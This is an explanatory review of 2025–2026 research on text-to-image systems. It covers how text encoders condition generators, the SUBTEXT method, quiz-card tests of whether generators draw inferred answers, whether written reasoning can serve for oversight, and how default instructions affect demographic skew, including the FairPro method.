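Li, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Routing*, used one encoder, Qwen3-VL-4B, and varied only how its layers were combined. Using the second-to-last layer alone scored 74.96 on GenAI-Bench, and averaging the layers equally scored 76.82. The best result, 79.07, came from letting each of the generator's 24 blocks learn its own mix of layers. On counting prompts, this method scored almost 10 points higher than the second-to-last layer. A single learned mix for all blocks did no better than the equal average, so the benefit seems to come from giving different parts of the generator different information.

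*Lens* (2026) trained four versions of a generator, differing only in the encoder, on 130 million pictures with English captions. Stronger encoders improved prompt-following, shortened training, and let the generator follow prompts in other languages. Since the captions were all in English, the encoder must supply the multilingual ability, presumably by giving similar vectors to sentences that mean the same thing.

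*i1*, by contrast, found that T5Gemma, a modern relative of T5, was a better text encoder than both Qwen3 and Qwen3-VL. On DPG-Bench, which uses long, detailed prompts, the 2-billion-parameter T5Gemma scored 84.66 and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL scored 82.07. Chat training had little effect, and a larger T5Gemma was not reliably better. However, the comparison used last-layer vectors and cross-attention, both of which other studies had found to disadvantage decoder-only models. It is unclear whether T5Gemma would still win if the Qwen models' vectors were averaged across layers.

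*i1* also attributes an apparent benefit of a second encoder to the adapter, the small network that converts an encoder's vectors for the generator. Adding a second encoder to T5Gemma raised a score for drawing long passages of text from 0.211 to as much as 0.303. But supplying T5Gemma's own vectors twice, through two separate adapters, raised it to 0.309, and keeping one encoder but enlarging its adapter raised it to 0.414. The older practice of combining CLIP with T5 may have helped partly for the same reason.

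### Prompts that need detail and prompts that need inference

All of these experiments retrained the generator along with each new encoder, so the generator's weights also differed from run to run. Abdulrahman and colleagues avoided this with SUBTEXT, the method they used on the cherry tree prompt and published in November 2026. It trains only the encoder of a finished generator.

The experiments distinguish two kinds of prompt. An **elaboration prompt**, such as one for three ceramic cups to the right of a wooden fork, states what the picture must show and only needs more detail. A **reasoning prompt** leaves out something the picture must show, so the system has to infer it. "A cherry tree in winter" implies bare branches, and a kettle left on the stove long after it boiled dry should have a scorched base. Deleting an inferable detail from a fully specified prompt also produces a reasoning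 prompt.

The training set had 51,200 elaboration prompts and 14,400 reasoning prompts. The team generated most of the reasoning prompts with a language model, then had the model check whether each prompt's wording revealed the answer. About half failed this check. Qwen3-VL-32B, acting as the reviser, rewrote every prompt once.

### How SUBTEXT trains the encoder

The first part of the method is velocity matching. "Velocity" is the generator's output v, the direction from the picture to the noise. Training on one prompt goes as follows:

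1. The encoder converts the plain prompt into vectors, and the generator starts drawing from random noise with them.
2. At each noise level, the generator computes v for the half-finished picture.
3. For the same half-finished picture, it also computes the v that it would produce with vectors for the rewritten prompt.
4. Training adjusts the encoder to shrink the difference between the two outputs.
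5. The drawing moves one step on, still following the plain prompt, and the comparison repeats.

In symbols, with p for the plain prompt, p′ for the rewrite and E for the encoder, the quantity to reduce is

L_vel = average over steps of w·‖v(z, σ, E(p)) − v(z, σ, E(p′))‖²

where w is a weight for each step. Only the first term trains the encoder, and the second serves as a fixed target. The half-finished pictures come from the plain prompt because those are the ones the system will meet in use. When the team instead trained the encoder on finished pictures that the generator had drawn from the rewrites, both kinds of prompt did worse.

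Velocity matching has a weakness when the rewrite adds something new. The encoder outputs one vector per token of the plain prompt, so it has no separate vectors for "bare" or "branches" and must encode that content in the vectors for "cherry", "tree" and "winter".

The set-matching loss gives the new content its own positions. The encoder gets 96 spare positions after the prompt, which the generator processes like any other text vectors. The original encoder processes the full rewrite, and the team records its vectors for the content words that the rewrite added, about 33 tokens on average. An algorithm then pairs each of these target vectors with one spare position so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. The loss is the average mismatch over the M pairs:

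L_set = (1/M)·Σ(1 − cos(s, t))

Here, s is the vector in the spare position and t is its target. The cosine is 1 when s and t point in the same direction. The pairing ignores word order because it makes no difference whether "bare" comes before or after "snow-covered". Forcing the original order lowered the results for both kinds of prompt.

The full training objective is L_vel + λ·L_set. The team chose λ so that both terms produce equally large gradients in the encoder at the start of training.

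### Results with a frozen generator

In the main tests, the team trained only the T5 encoder of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (SD3.5-Medium). They turned each test prompt into a checklist of requirements, and a VLM judged which ones the picture met. The VLM agreed with GPT-6 Sol on 90% of requirements, and GPT-6 Sol agreed with Gemini 3.1 Pro on 93%, so the VLM is probably not much less accurate than a stronger judge.

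On reasoning prompts, adding the reviser to the original encoder raised the share of requirements met from 37.7% to 50.8%. SUBTEXT, with no reviser running, reached 43.0%, recovering 41% of that gain, and velocity matching alone recovered 20%. On elaboration prompts, the reviser raised the original encoder's share only from 69.3% to 72.1%. SUBTEXT reached 72.4% without the reviser, and velocity matching alone came close to that.

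Part of the reviser's benefit on elaboration prompts may have little to do with understanding. Repeating each short GenEval prompt 12 times raised the score of the *i1* generator trained only on long captions from 0.17 to 0.49. Rewriting the prompts raised it to 0.73. Generators trained on long captions seem to work better with long prompts, even when the extra words add no information.

Reasoning prompts seem to need a capable language model. SUBTEXT also tested smaller revisers from the same family as the 32-billion-parameter one. With the original encoder, the score was 46.3% for the 8-billion version and 39.5% for the 2-billion version, barely above the 37.7% with no reviser.

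With velocity matching alone and about the same number of trainable parameters, training the generator recovered 31% of the reasoning gain, while training the encoder recovered 20%. The encoder did better than the generator only with the set-matching loss. The encoder is therefore not necessarily the better part to train, but it can learn new content if the training allows it.

To check whether the generator used the spare positions, the team combined vectors from the original and retrained encoders. On SD3.5-Medium, keeping the original vectors for the prompt and adding only SUBTEXT's spare positions raised the reasoning score by 3.4 points, but most of the elaboration gain came from the prompt's own positions. On FLUX.2-klein, a small and fast relative of FLUX.2 [dev], the spare positions alone gave the full reasoning gain. Spare positions from a different prompt lowered that model's score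 below the original.

The team also trained SUBTEXT separately for FLUX.2-klein, whose encoder is the language model Qwen3-8B, and for Qwen-Image-2.1, a newer Qwen model whose encoder is the VLM Qwen3-VL-8B. The table shows the percentage of requirements met.

| Generator | Kind of prompt | Original | With reviser | SUBTEXT | Share of gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-Medium | Elaboration | 69.3 | 72.1 | 72.4 | 110% |
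| SD3.5-Medium | Reasoning | 37.7 | 50.8 | 43.0 | 41% |
| FLUX.2-klein | Elaboration | 85.3 | 87.6 | 86.9 | 69% |
| FLUX.2-klein | Reasoning | 47.4 | 61.8 | 52.8 | 38% |
| Qwen-Image-2.1 | Elaboration | 76.9 | 86.2 | 86.5 | 103% |
| Qwen-Image-2.1 | Reasoning | 42.0 | 61.6 | 53.4 | 58% |

Using a modern language model as the encoder did not remove the need for a reviser. Rewriting prompts raised Qwen-Image-2.1's score on reasoning prompts by 19.6 points, a larger gain than for SD3.5-Medium, which uses the older T5. Qwen-Image-2.1's encoder, Qwen3-VL-8B, can probably work out in conversation what a cherry tree looks like in winter, but a single pass over the prompt evidently doesn't put enough of that information into the vectors.

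On FLUX.2-klein, adding the set-matching loss to velocity matching raised the share of the reasoning gain recovered from 25% to 38%. The loss mattered less on Qwen-Image-2.1, where velocity matching alone recovered 51% of the gain and did slightly better than the full method on elaboration prompts.

The retrained T5 encoder also worked in SD3.5-Large and FLUX.1-schnell, which use the same T5 model but were not used in the training. Moved unchanged from SD3.5-Medium, it recovered 34% of the reviser's reasoning gain in SD3.5-Large and 36% in FLUX.1-schnell. This is strong evidence that changing the encoder alone can change how well a system follows instructions, and that these generators can draw more than they do from a plain prompt.

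The experiment shows only roughly how much the encoder limits current products. Even with the full rewrite, SD3.5-Medium missed about half the requirements on reasoning prompts. The reviser may have added the wrong details, the encoder may have represented them badly, or the generator may have been unable to draw them. SUBTEXT also learns its reviser's mistakes.

None of these experiments measured safety. The SUBTEXT team removed prompts that a moderation classifier flagged or that contained sexual keywords, and told the model that generated the reasoning prompts to avoid violence. The results therefore don't show whether the retrained encoder makes unsafe pictures more or less common. If a prompt only hints at an injury, an encoder that fills in what prompts imply could lead to an accurate but gory picture. Changing the encoder's vectors can also make pictures milder, as Poppi and colleagues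 found, but that was their aim.

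## Experiments that remove the answer from the prompt

A prompt reviser can improve a picture by adding detail, lengthening the prompt, or working out something the user only implied. A general score for following instructions doesn't separate these effects. In November 2026, Chu and colleagues isolated the effect of working out what was implied. They gave image systems questions with one right answer, deleted the answer from the revised prompt while keeping the rest, and checked whether the system could still produce the answer.

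### Questions on a card

Each test item is a picture of a card with a title, a question and an empty box. The system has to return the same card with the answer written in the box. Every card comes with the same text prompt, an instruction to complete the task and leave everything else unchanged, so the system receives the question only as part of the image.

| Task | What the card asks for | Test cards |
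|---|---|---|
| Copy | A random string, reproduced exactly | 200 |
| Instruction | A word changed by a rule, such as spelling it backwards | 216 |
| Context | The right word from a short passage about named people | 300 |
| Visual | An answer about a scene of coloured shapes | 400 |
| Arithmetic | The value of a short expression | 300 |
| Factual | A capital, author, chemical symbol or similar fact | 579 |

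A Copy card shows the whole answer, while an Arithmetic or Factual card shows none of it. The multimodal model Qwen3.8-Max transcribed the contents of the box without access to the question or the correct answer, and a result counted as correct only if the transcription matched the answer exactly.

The researchers compared five conditions:

- Default: the system gets only the card and the fixed prompt.
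- Rewrite: a reviser looks at the card and writes a longer, more explicit prompt, which often contains the answer.
- Delete: the system gets the same rewritten prompt without the answer.
- Render: the prompt states the answer and asks a unified model to write it in the box.
- Think: a unified model reasons in text before it draws.

Qwen3.8-Max also did the deleting. It removed accented variants, answers spelled out letter by letter, and leftovers such as the "D.C." in "Washington, D.C."

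### The effect of deleting the answer

The table shows the percentage of cards that each of five systems with openly available pipelines answered correctly. MiniMax-H3 generates video, so its score is for the last frame.

| Condition | Qwen-Image-2.1 | FLUX.3-klein | FLUX.2-klein | LongCat-Image-Edit | MiniMax-H3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Rewrite | 86.0 | 83.4 | 55.5 | 20.4 | 98.3 |
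| Delete | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Rewrite scores cover all six tasks, but the Delete scores cover only Arithmetic and Factual cards, where the answer isn't on the card. Comparing scores on just these two tasks makes the drop for Qwen-Image-2.1 slightly larger, since it answered 90% to 95% of those cards correctly with the full rewrite.

The Default scores alone are weak evidence about reasoning, because the image models also scored 0% on Copy, which requires no reasoning. They may not have understood from the fixed prompt that they should write anything. The Delete condition largely deals with this objection, because its prompt keeps the reviser's other guidance. But deleting a word can leave an odd sentence that might confuse a generator. Replacing the answer with a wrong one would avoid this, and a generator that merely copies should then write the wrong answer.

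When used as chat models, the language models that serve as the four image systems' text encoders correctly answered at least 86% of Factual questions and 83% of Arithmetic ones. FLUX.2-klein's encoder doesn't accept images, so the researchers gave it the questions as text. In the Default condition, that encoder received only the fixed prompt, without the question on the card. The other three systems' encoders did process the card, so those systems' failures are more informative.

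### Unified models that reason before drawing

SenseNova, a unified model, answered 18.7% of cards correctly by default, almost entirely because it could copy strings. On the other tasks it scored between 0% and 5%. When it reasoned in text first, its score rose to 96.0%.

SenseNova's written reasoning contained the correct answer for 290 of 300 cards, and 287 of those 290 pictures (99%) were correct. Only one of the other ten pictures was correct, but ten cards is a small sample, and they may have been harder in other ways. SenseNova scored 99.7% in the Render condition, where the prompt supplied the answer, which is more direct evidence that the written answer causes the correct picture.

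Other unified models made much less use of written answers. InternVL-U's reasoning contained the answer for 148 cards, but only 36 of those pictures were correct, and none were correct for the other 152 cards. Emu3.5 answered 34.3% of the questions correctly in text, but its image generation module doesn't receive the answer the model writes in thinking mode. With thinking on, it scored 0.5%. Written reasoning can therefore help only if the image generation module receives it and is good at following it.

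### Information that is present but unused

The encoder in Qwen-Image-2.1 can answer most of the questions when asked in conversation, so its hidden states might contain the answer even when it writes nothing. Chu and colleagues tested this with a probe, which recovers information from a model's internal vectors.

A chat model chooses its next token by passing a hidden state h through a final layer called the language-model head. In simplified form, the head computes

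scores = W·h

where W is a large matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. Image generation doesn't use the head, but the researchers applied it to the hidden states that Qwen-Image-2.1 passes to its generator. For 140 of 150 Factual questions, the first token of the correct answer was among the ten highest-scoring tokens, out of a vocabulary of well over 100,000. The generator wrote none of these answers.

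Information is present in the conditioning vectors if some method, such as a probe, can recover it. The generator uses that information if changing it would change the picture. Testing for use requires an intervention, such as deleting a word or altering a vector.

The encoder may not have settled on an answer, despite the probe's result. The ten tokens for a question about Spain's capital could include the start of "Barcelona" as well as "Madrid", and the first token may be only part of a word. Still, the hidden states strongly hinted at the answer, and the generator didn't draw it. Its training probably explains why. The language-model head learned to turn hidden states into next words, whereas the generator learned to turn the hidden states of captions into the pictures they describe. An answer missing from the caption would rarely have helped it predict the picture.

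In *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway*, Huang, Kim and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap with ordinary prompts. They studied objects that a prompt mentions but that shouldn't appear in the scene, such as the tiger in "The coach is as fierce as a tiger". Using only the vector for "tiger", their probe had to distinguish this prompt from one in which the coach stands next to a tiger. With vectors from Qwen-Image's encoder, the probe was correct for 100% of negated objects, 92% of objects that a character imagines or remembers, and 91% of figurative ones. Qwen-Image still showed the object inappropriately in 64%, 88% and 61% of its pictures, respectively. The rates for imagined and figurative objects are probably higher than ordinary users would see, because the team kept handwritten prompts for these groups only if the prompts had already made a generator fail. The negated prompts came from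 templates and weren't selected this way, and the eight systems in the study did worse, on average, on negated prompts from real users.

For objects hidden from view, such as a toy in a closed drawer, the same probe was right only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The encoder may not have represented that these objects were out of sight. The picture looks equally wrong whether the encoder lost this information or the generator ignored it, but the two problems need different fixes.

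In *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think*, Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026) directly tested what information image generators use by removing some of it from the conditioning. They replaced each word's vector with an average of the same word's vectors at the same position in unrelated sentences. This preserves the word's meaning and place in the prompt but erases what the encoder computed about its relation to the other words. Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 Schnell and FLUX.2 Klein still produced images about as good and as faithful to the prompt as those from the full vectors. When the prompt describes what to draw, these generators evidently need little more than the words and their order.

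SUBTEXT got frozen generators to use inferred content by training the encoder to imitate the vectors of the missing words. Generators can apparently use an inference when it is encoded like an ordinary word.

### Fine-tuning the generator

Chu and colleagues also tried to train the generators to supply the answers themselves. They fine-tuned each generator separately on each task with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and freezes the original ones. Each training pair was an empty card and the same card with the answer filled in. Each run made 2,500 updates and penalized errors inside the box more heavily than errors elsewhere. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on test cards.

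| Task | FLUX.2-klein | FLUX.3-klein | Qwen-Image-2.1 | LongCat-Image-Edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 79.5 | 92.5 | 91.5 | 81.0 |
| Instruction, trained rules | 10.0 | 81.7 | 11.7 | 10.0 |
| Instruction, new rule | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Context | 8.0 | 28.5 | 9.0 | 0.5 |
| Visual | 6.5 | 7.0 | 3.5 | 8.0 |
| Arithmetic | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Factual | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Fine-tuning fixed most of the copying failure, so the generators could learn what the box was for. It also taught FLUX.3-klein some rules for manipulating visible letters. The model correctly spelled 92% of new words backwards, but it always failed to drop a word's first letter, which it had not been trained to do.

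Training barely improved the generators' results on arithmetic or facts. They scored 0% even on Factual cards from the training set, each of which they had seen about 19 times, so they had not memorised the answers. The researchers report the same pattern with more data, larger LoRAs, and LoRAs on the text encoder.

Poor lettering explains only part of this. In a separate test, the researchers trained the generators to write an answer that the prompt supplied. FLUX.3-klein then wrote 99.0% of the answers correctly and Qwen-Image-2.1 wrote 93.0%, but LongCat-Image-Edit wrote only 52.5%. LongCat's low Rewrite score may therefore result more from poor spelling than from poor reasoning.

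Niu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?*, had more success with BAGEL. Their prompts asked for pictures of objects, for example as many erasers as the result of 3 − 2. They had BAGEL reason in text and draw thousands of pictures, then used BAGEL itself to select the correct ones. They discarded the reasoning and trained BAGEL to go straight from the prompts to the selected pictures. On the easiest problems, its score without written reasoning rose from 7% to 29%, compared with 60% when it reasoned in text.

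This kind of training can therefore teach a model to do some reasoning internally instead of in text. But on a harder task, where BAGEL had to follow a chain of made-up rules to choose between two objects, it learned to draw the same object every time. It improved only when the researchers trained it on easy chains first.

### How far the result extends

The closed systems GPT-Image-2.5, Gemini-3-Pro-Image and Nano-Banana-2.1 answered 98.0%, 94.1% and 92.0% of the cards. Outsiders can't repeat the central test on these systems because they can't delete the answer from the text inside them. Chu and colleagues rely partly on documentation, including OpenAI's statement that a chat model revises prompts in its image tool. That documentation makes it plausible that a language model supplies the answers, but a generator with some reasoning ability of its own could get the same scores.

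Alibaba's customers can turn prompt revision off, which allows a partial test. With the same cards and random seeds, turning revision on raised Qwen-Image-2.0-Pro's score from 0% to 91.7% and raised the score of another image model, Wan2.6-Image, from 0% to 81.7%. The percentages are consistent with only ten cards per task, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. The test is partial because revision adds the reviser's instructions as well as the answer. Qwen-Image-2.0-Pro's score on Copy rose from 0% to 60%, even though the answer was already on the card.

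Google Cloud's documentation lists only a high thinking level for Gemini 3 Pro Image, but Gemini 3.1 Flash Image also has a minimal level, which reduces thinking as far as possible. A researcher could compare the high and minimal levels of Flash Image, though "minimal" may still include some reasoning.

Few people ask an image generator to fill in a quiz card, and the task requires exact spelling as well as reasoning. Niu and colleagues avoided both problems by putting the question in the text prompt and asking for pictures of objects. Their results still agree with those of the card test. The original Qwen-Image averaged 5%, and BAGEL rose from 3% to 51% when it reasoned in text.

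Results are less extreme for prompts that require general knowledge. In *Think-Then-Generate*, Kou, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen-Image on WISE, a benchmark of such prompts with scores from 0 to 1. The model scored 0.61 without any written reasoning. A generator may already have learned many of the necessary associations, such as which flowers go with Mother's Day, from captions.

Kou and colleagues then trained Qwen-Image's encoder, a language model, to reason and rewrite the prompt before encoding it. This raised the score to 0.74 with the generator unchanged. Training the encoder and generator together with reinforcement learning raised it to 0.79. Most of the improvement came from the language model, but the generator already scored far above zero before this training.

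The failures could come from how the generators were trained, or they could mean that a network which works only with pictures can't reason about writing. To test this, Chu and colleagues trained small generators from scratch without a text encoder or text tokens. These models received a picture of a problem and produced a picture of the solution, either at once or as a series of frames that each added one step.

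The models learned to reason. One with 130 million parameters solved 78.6% of unseen word problems when it wrote out the steps frame by frame, and 1.2% when it had to answer in a single picture. Larger models also made fewer mistakes per step. With N as the number of parameters, the error rate on text tasks followed

error ≈ 49.6·N^(−0.360)

The researchers fitted this curve to models of up to 130 million parameters, and it predicted the error of a 458-million-parameter model to within 2%.

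Pixels are therefore not the obstacle, and Chu and colleagues conclude that the problem is how developers train current generators. That seems right, though the models also differed in design: the small ones worked directly on pixels, whereas Qwen-Image and FLUX work on latents compressed by a VAE. The small models were also trained on narrow families of problems in one fixed font and never learned to draw ordinary scenes, so they are evidence of what is possible but can't replace current generators.

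*DiffThinker* (2025) makes compression a less likely cause. It fine-tuned the editing version of Qwen-Image, which does use a VAE, separately for mazes, Sudoku, jigsaws and other visual puzzles. The result outperformed Qwen3-VL-32B, a larger VLM fine-tuned on the same data, by 39%. This training may have worked better than training on Factual cards partly because a maze, unlike a question about a capital city, contains everything needed to solve it. The skill may be fragile, as *EndoCoT* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that DiffThinker failed on unfamiliar maze sizes and Sudoku fonts.

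### Written text as a point of oversight

If a system can't draw an inferred answer without first writing it down, a person or a checker can read the inference before the picture exists. They could then correct the text, block the request, or record where a mistake arose. SenseNova drew the correct answer in 99% of cases where its reasoning contained it, so its text would be a good guide to the picture.

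It would be a poor guide for many other unified models. In *UReason*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested eight of them on prompts that required reasoning. Each model wrote out its reasoning, ending with a refined prompt that described the intended picture. BAGEL's pictures were correct 17.8% of the time when it drew from the original prompt and all of this text, but 62.6% when it received only the refined prompt. All eight models did better with the refined prompt alone. The intermediate reasoning seems to distract the part of the model that draws, so someone could read a correct plan and still get a picture that departs from it.

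A statement that something is absent can be especially misleading to an image generator. Huang and colleagues found that Qwen-Image's official reviser usually stated that an unwanted object was absent. On negated prompts, this raised the share of Qwen-Image pictures that wrongly showed the object from 64% to 81%. Across both revisers and all five open generators in the study, the object wrongly appeared in 38% of pictures when the revised prompt said it was absent, and in 2% when the prompt didn't mention it. A reviewer might approve "no weapon is visible" as a safe prompt, although leaving out the word "weapon" would be safer.

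Oversight of this kind also requires access to the text, and some commercial services plan pictures without showing customers the plan. Other systems may have little or no text to show. Jeon, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Reasoning in Continuous Space for Unified Multimodal Models*, first trained BAGEL to reason in text, then gradually introduced steps in which the model feeds a hidden state back into itself instead of choosing a word. A further round of training rewarded hidden steps that helped predict the target picture, but the reward did not encourage steps that people could understand. The final model scored 0.88 on GenEval, up from 0.81 for the original BAGEL, which gives developers a reason to adopt such methods.

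Dai and colleagues did something similar with the editing version of Qwen-Image, training its encoder and generator together. The encoder repeatedly updates a hidden state before the system produces the final picture, and the system averaged 92.1% on mazes, Sudoku and similar puzzles. The system can turn each intermediate state into a picture, so an overseer could still watch a path through a maze develop. It would be harder to follow a judgement with no obvious visual form, such as whether a request is a joke. *Show, Don't Tell* (2026) also replaces written reasoning with hidden states, in this case while the model generates the picture.

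Even the full text wouldn't reveal everything that determines a picture. The deletion test concerns answers that the generator couldn't supply by itself. But if the prompt doesn't mention an engineer's gender, age or skin colour, the generator can choose them from what it learned in training.

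## Experiments that change the hidden default instruction

When the language component turns a prompt such as "a botanist" into vectors, it may also skew them towards one gender, age, ethnicity or build. Researchers can change one influence on those vectors, the developer's default instruction, while keeping the user's words, the random noise and all the trained weights the same.

In *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, Park and colleagues first compared the people drawn by different image models, then ran two of those models with different default instructions. The second experiment is much better evidence of what the instruction does.

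### Scoring demographic skew

The benchmark has 1,024 prompts, 256 at each of four levels of detail.

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Occupation | "A CEO" |
| Simple | "An Asian CEO" |
| Context | "An Asian CEO is listening to music" |
| Rewritten | A paragraph on the CEO's desk, lighting and expression, written by the language model Qwen2.5-7B |

Each model generated ten images per prompt, using the same ten random seeds throughout. A VLM, Llama 3.2, then labelled the main person's apparent gender, age, ethnicity and body type. The researchers excluded any attribute stated in the prompt from the score, so they scored images for "an Asian CEO" only on gender, age and body type.

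For one prompt and one attribute with N categories, let p be the list of shares that the ten images gave to each category, and u the even split. The bias score is

bias = ‖p − u‖ / √(1 − 1/N)

where ‖ ‖ is the ordinary length of a vector. Suppose nine of ten images of "a botanist" show men. With two genders, p is (0.9, 0.1) and u is (0.5, 0.5). The differences are 0.4 and −0.4, so the length is √0.32, or about 0.57. Dividing by √0.5, about 0.71, gives 0.8. Ten men would score 1, and five men and five women would score 0. The study averages these scores over all prompts.

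Nine women would also score 0.8, since the score doesn't depend on which gender is in the majority. Because each prompt gets its own score before the averaging, a model that draws every engineer as a man and every nurse as a woman scores 1 on both, even though half the people it draws are women. Even a model that chose gender by a fair coin flip would average about 0.25 rather than zero, because ten flips usually split unevenly.

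### Comparing models

Two sizes of Stable Diffusion 3.5 and two FLUX.1 models use the older encoders CLIP and T5. The other two models, Qwen-Image and SANA, use language models trained to follow instructions. SANA is an open image generator that encodes prompts with Google's Gemma 2. A later version of the paper extends the comparison to eight models, four of each kind.

The table shows the bias scores from a second judge, the VLM InternVL3, averaged over the four attributes.

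| Model | Occupation | Simple | Context | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-Medium | 0.773 | 0.821 | 0.836 | 0.861 |
| SD3.5-Large | 0.756 | 0.801 | 0.827 | 0.841 |
| FLUX.1 [dev] | 0.805 | 0.826 | 0.818 | 0.851 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext | 0.837 | 0.830 | 0.841 | 0.859 |
| SANA | 0.845 | 0.865 | 0.859 | 0.878 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.848 | 0.863 | 0.876 | 0.881 |

SANA and Qwen-Image are the most skewed at every level, but only by a small margin. Averaged over the levels, SANA scores 0.020 higher than FLUX.1 Kontext, which scores 0.036 higher than SD3.5-Large. The models in the older group therefore differ by more than the gap between the groups.

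Skew generally increases as prompts get longer. All six models scored higher on the rewritten prompts than on the plain occupations, although the main judge found a small decrease for SANA, from 0.857 to 0.848. The two Stable Diffusion models changed the most. SD3.5-Medium scored 0.861 on rewritten prompts, higher than Qwen-Image scored on plain ones. So a language model that rewrites prompts can add skew even when the image generator uses an older text encoder.

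Qwen2.5-7B's rewrites gave a cab driver "his weathered face" and turned a home health aide into a woman in her late 40s. Each rewrite was used for all ten images, so any rewrite that names a gender should push the gender score close to 1, even if the rewriting model picked that gender at random. A service that writes a new rewrite for each image might produce more variety than these scores suggest.

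The models with newer encoders also matched their prompts best, as measured by the similarity of CLIP's vectors for the prompt and the picture. This alignment score had a correlation of 0.948 with the bias score across the prompt levels, and Park and colleagues conclude that improving alignment increases bias. The correlation is weak evidence for a trade-off, since longer prompts tend to raise both scores.

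### The same model without its instruction

Qwen-Image's default instruction is to describe colours, shapes and positions. SANA's is for the language model to write an "Enhanced prompt", and it includes worked examples, one with "a diverse crowd of people" in a city street. Neither instruction mentions the gender of anyone with an occupation.

The instruction still affects which gender the language model associates with an occupation. For each of the 256 occupations, Park and colleagues had the language model choose between a sentence about a man and a sentence about a woman, and recorded the probability of each choice. Without the default instruction, 27% of the occupations that had leaned male became neutral, as did 36% of those that had leaned female.

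They also measured the encoder's vectors. They averaged the vectors for words such as "man", "boy" and "he" into a male direction g_m, did the same for female words to get g_f, and compared each occupation's vector o with both:

lean = cos(g_m, o) − cos(g_f, o)

A positive result means that the occupation's vector is closer to the male words. Removing the instruction moved the results considerably closer to zero. Vectors like these condition the generator, so this result is more directly related to the generated image than a choice between sentences is. But a generator can ignore information in its conditioning, as the quiz-card experiments showed.

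A third test compared SANA's images with text written by its encoder, Gemma 2. SANA normally uses Gemma 2 only to produce vectors, but here the researchers had it reply in text to the same default instruction and prompt, ten times per prompt. For "A farmer", all ten replies contained male words and all ten images showed men. The researchers labelled a prompt's replies male or female when more than half of the ten were, and labelled its images the same way. The two labels matched for 64% of the occupation prompts, 55% of the simple ones and 53% of the context ones.

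That agreement is modest, and it doesn't show that the language model determined what appeared in the images. Gemma 2 and SANA's generator could each have learned to associate farmers with men from their own training data. The test also lacks a comparison without the instruction, because Gemma 2 didn't produce coherent descriptions when it was removed. Qwen-Image's encoder was unsuitable for the test because it tended to reply that it could see only a blank picture.

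The generated images are the most direct evidence, and removing the instruction changed them little. Qwen-Image's average bias score fell from 0.902 to 0.890, and SANA's fell from 0.876 to 0.867. Qwen-Image's gender score fell from 0.925 to 0.917, meaning the more common gender's average share of the ten images fell from about 96.3% to 95.9%. SANA's gender score rose from 0.906 to 0.916.

Removing the default instruction barely changed Qwen-Image's score on occupation prompts. With InternVL3 as the judge, it scored 0.848 with the instruction and 0.844 without it, while SD3.5-Medium scored 0.773. Nearly all of the gap between the two models must come from something else, such as the language model's weights, the generator or the training images. These results don't support Park and colleagues' claim that default instructions are "a primary driver" of the skew.

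The default instruction doesn't do much for prompt-following either. *i1* reports only slight gains from adding Qwen-Image's instruction to Qwen3-VL encoders. In Park and colleagues' test, removing the instruction lowered Qwen-Image's alignment score on occupation prompts from 0.277 to 0.272.

### How the instruction reaches the picture

The instruction reaches Qwen-Image's generator only through its effect on the user's words and on the five template tokens that follow them. These template tokens matter more than their content suggests. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* measured how attention from image regions to the text was distributed. On GenEval's short prompts, 76% of that attention went to the five template tokens. On DPG-Bench, where prompts average 82 tokens, the share was 29%.

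The same researchers replaced the template tokens' vectors with their average over 100 prompts. The pictures usually kept the same object, so these vectors contain little that is specific to one prompt. They could still contain information common to all prompts, including an effect of the default instruction. The swap would not have revealed this, because every prompt in the test presumably had the same instruction in front of it. A direct test would keep the prompt's vectors fixed and replace only the template tokens' vectors with ones computed without the instruction.

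### FairPro

Removing an instruction shows what that particular text contributes. Park and colleagues also tested how far a better instruction could move the pictures. Their method, FairPro, has the system's own language model write a new default instruction for each prompt. If u is the user's prompt, m is a fixed request to look for stereotypes, and LM is the language model, then

s = LM(m, u), and x = g(f(u; s), noise)

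The second formula is the ordinary one for an image generator. Only s has changed, and it now depends on u.

Given the prompt "An accountant", Qwen-Image's language model first generated reasoning that people often picture accountants as male and middle-aged or older. It then generated an instruction to describe someone in accounting while "ensuring representation of various genders, ages, racial and ethnic backgrounds". The encoder processed this text followed by the unchanged prompt. A single picture of an accountant can't represent various genders, so the instruction presumably works by making the vectors less tied to one gender, which gives the random noise more influence over the gender shown.

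The table gives the main judge's bias scores on occupation prompts with different instructions.

| Default instruction | SANA | Qwen-Image |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own | 0.857 | 0.859 |
| None | 0.847 | 0.845 |
| Fixed fairness instruction | 0.872 | 0.880 |
| Written without seeing the prompt | 0.842 | 0.849 |
| Written without reasoning first | 0.816 | 0.823 |
| FairPro | 0.746 | 0.804 |

A general instruction to be fair slightly raised the skew. To reduce it, the language model had to see the user's prompt when writing the hidden instruction, and having the model first identify the likely stereotype helped further. Having the model rewrite the user's prompt instead of the instruction also failed. It changed "A doctor" to "A healthcare professional in diverse settings", and the bias score was 0.862 for SANA and 0.850 for Qwen-Image. The small effect on the doctor is unsurprising because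 the rewrite asks for varied settings.

Across all four levels, FairPro lowered SANA's score from 0.876 to 0.790 and Qwen-Image's from 0.902 to 0.844. It also lowered both models' scores on 100 prompts from an older benchmark, TIBET. These reductions left most of the skew in place. Qwen-Image's gender score fell from 0.925 to 0.816, so on an average prompt about nine of the ten people still had the same gender.

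FairPro reduced prompt-following only slightly. Qwen-Image's alignment score fell from 0.297 to 0.291 on the simple prompts and stayed the same on the other three levels. SANA's fell slightly at every level, for example from 0.275 to 0.262 on occupation prompts. Qwen-Image's result shows that reducing skew does not have to worsen alignment.

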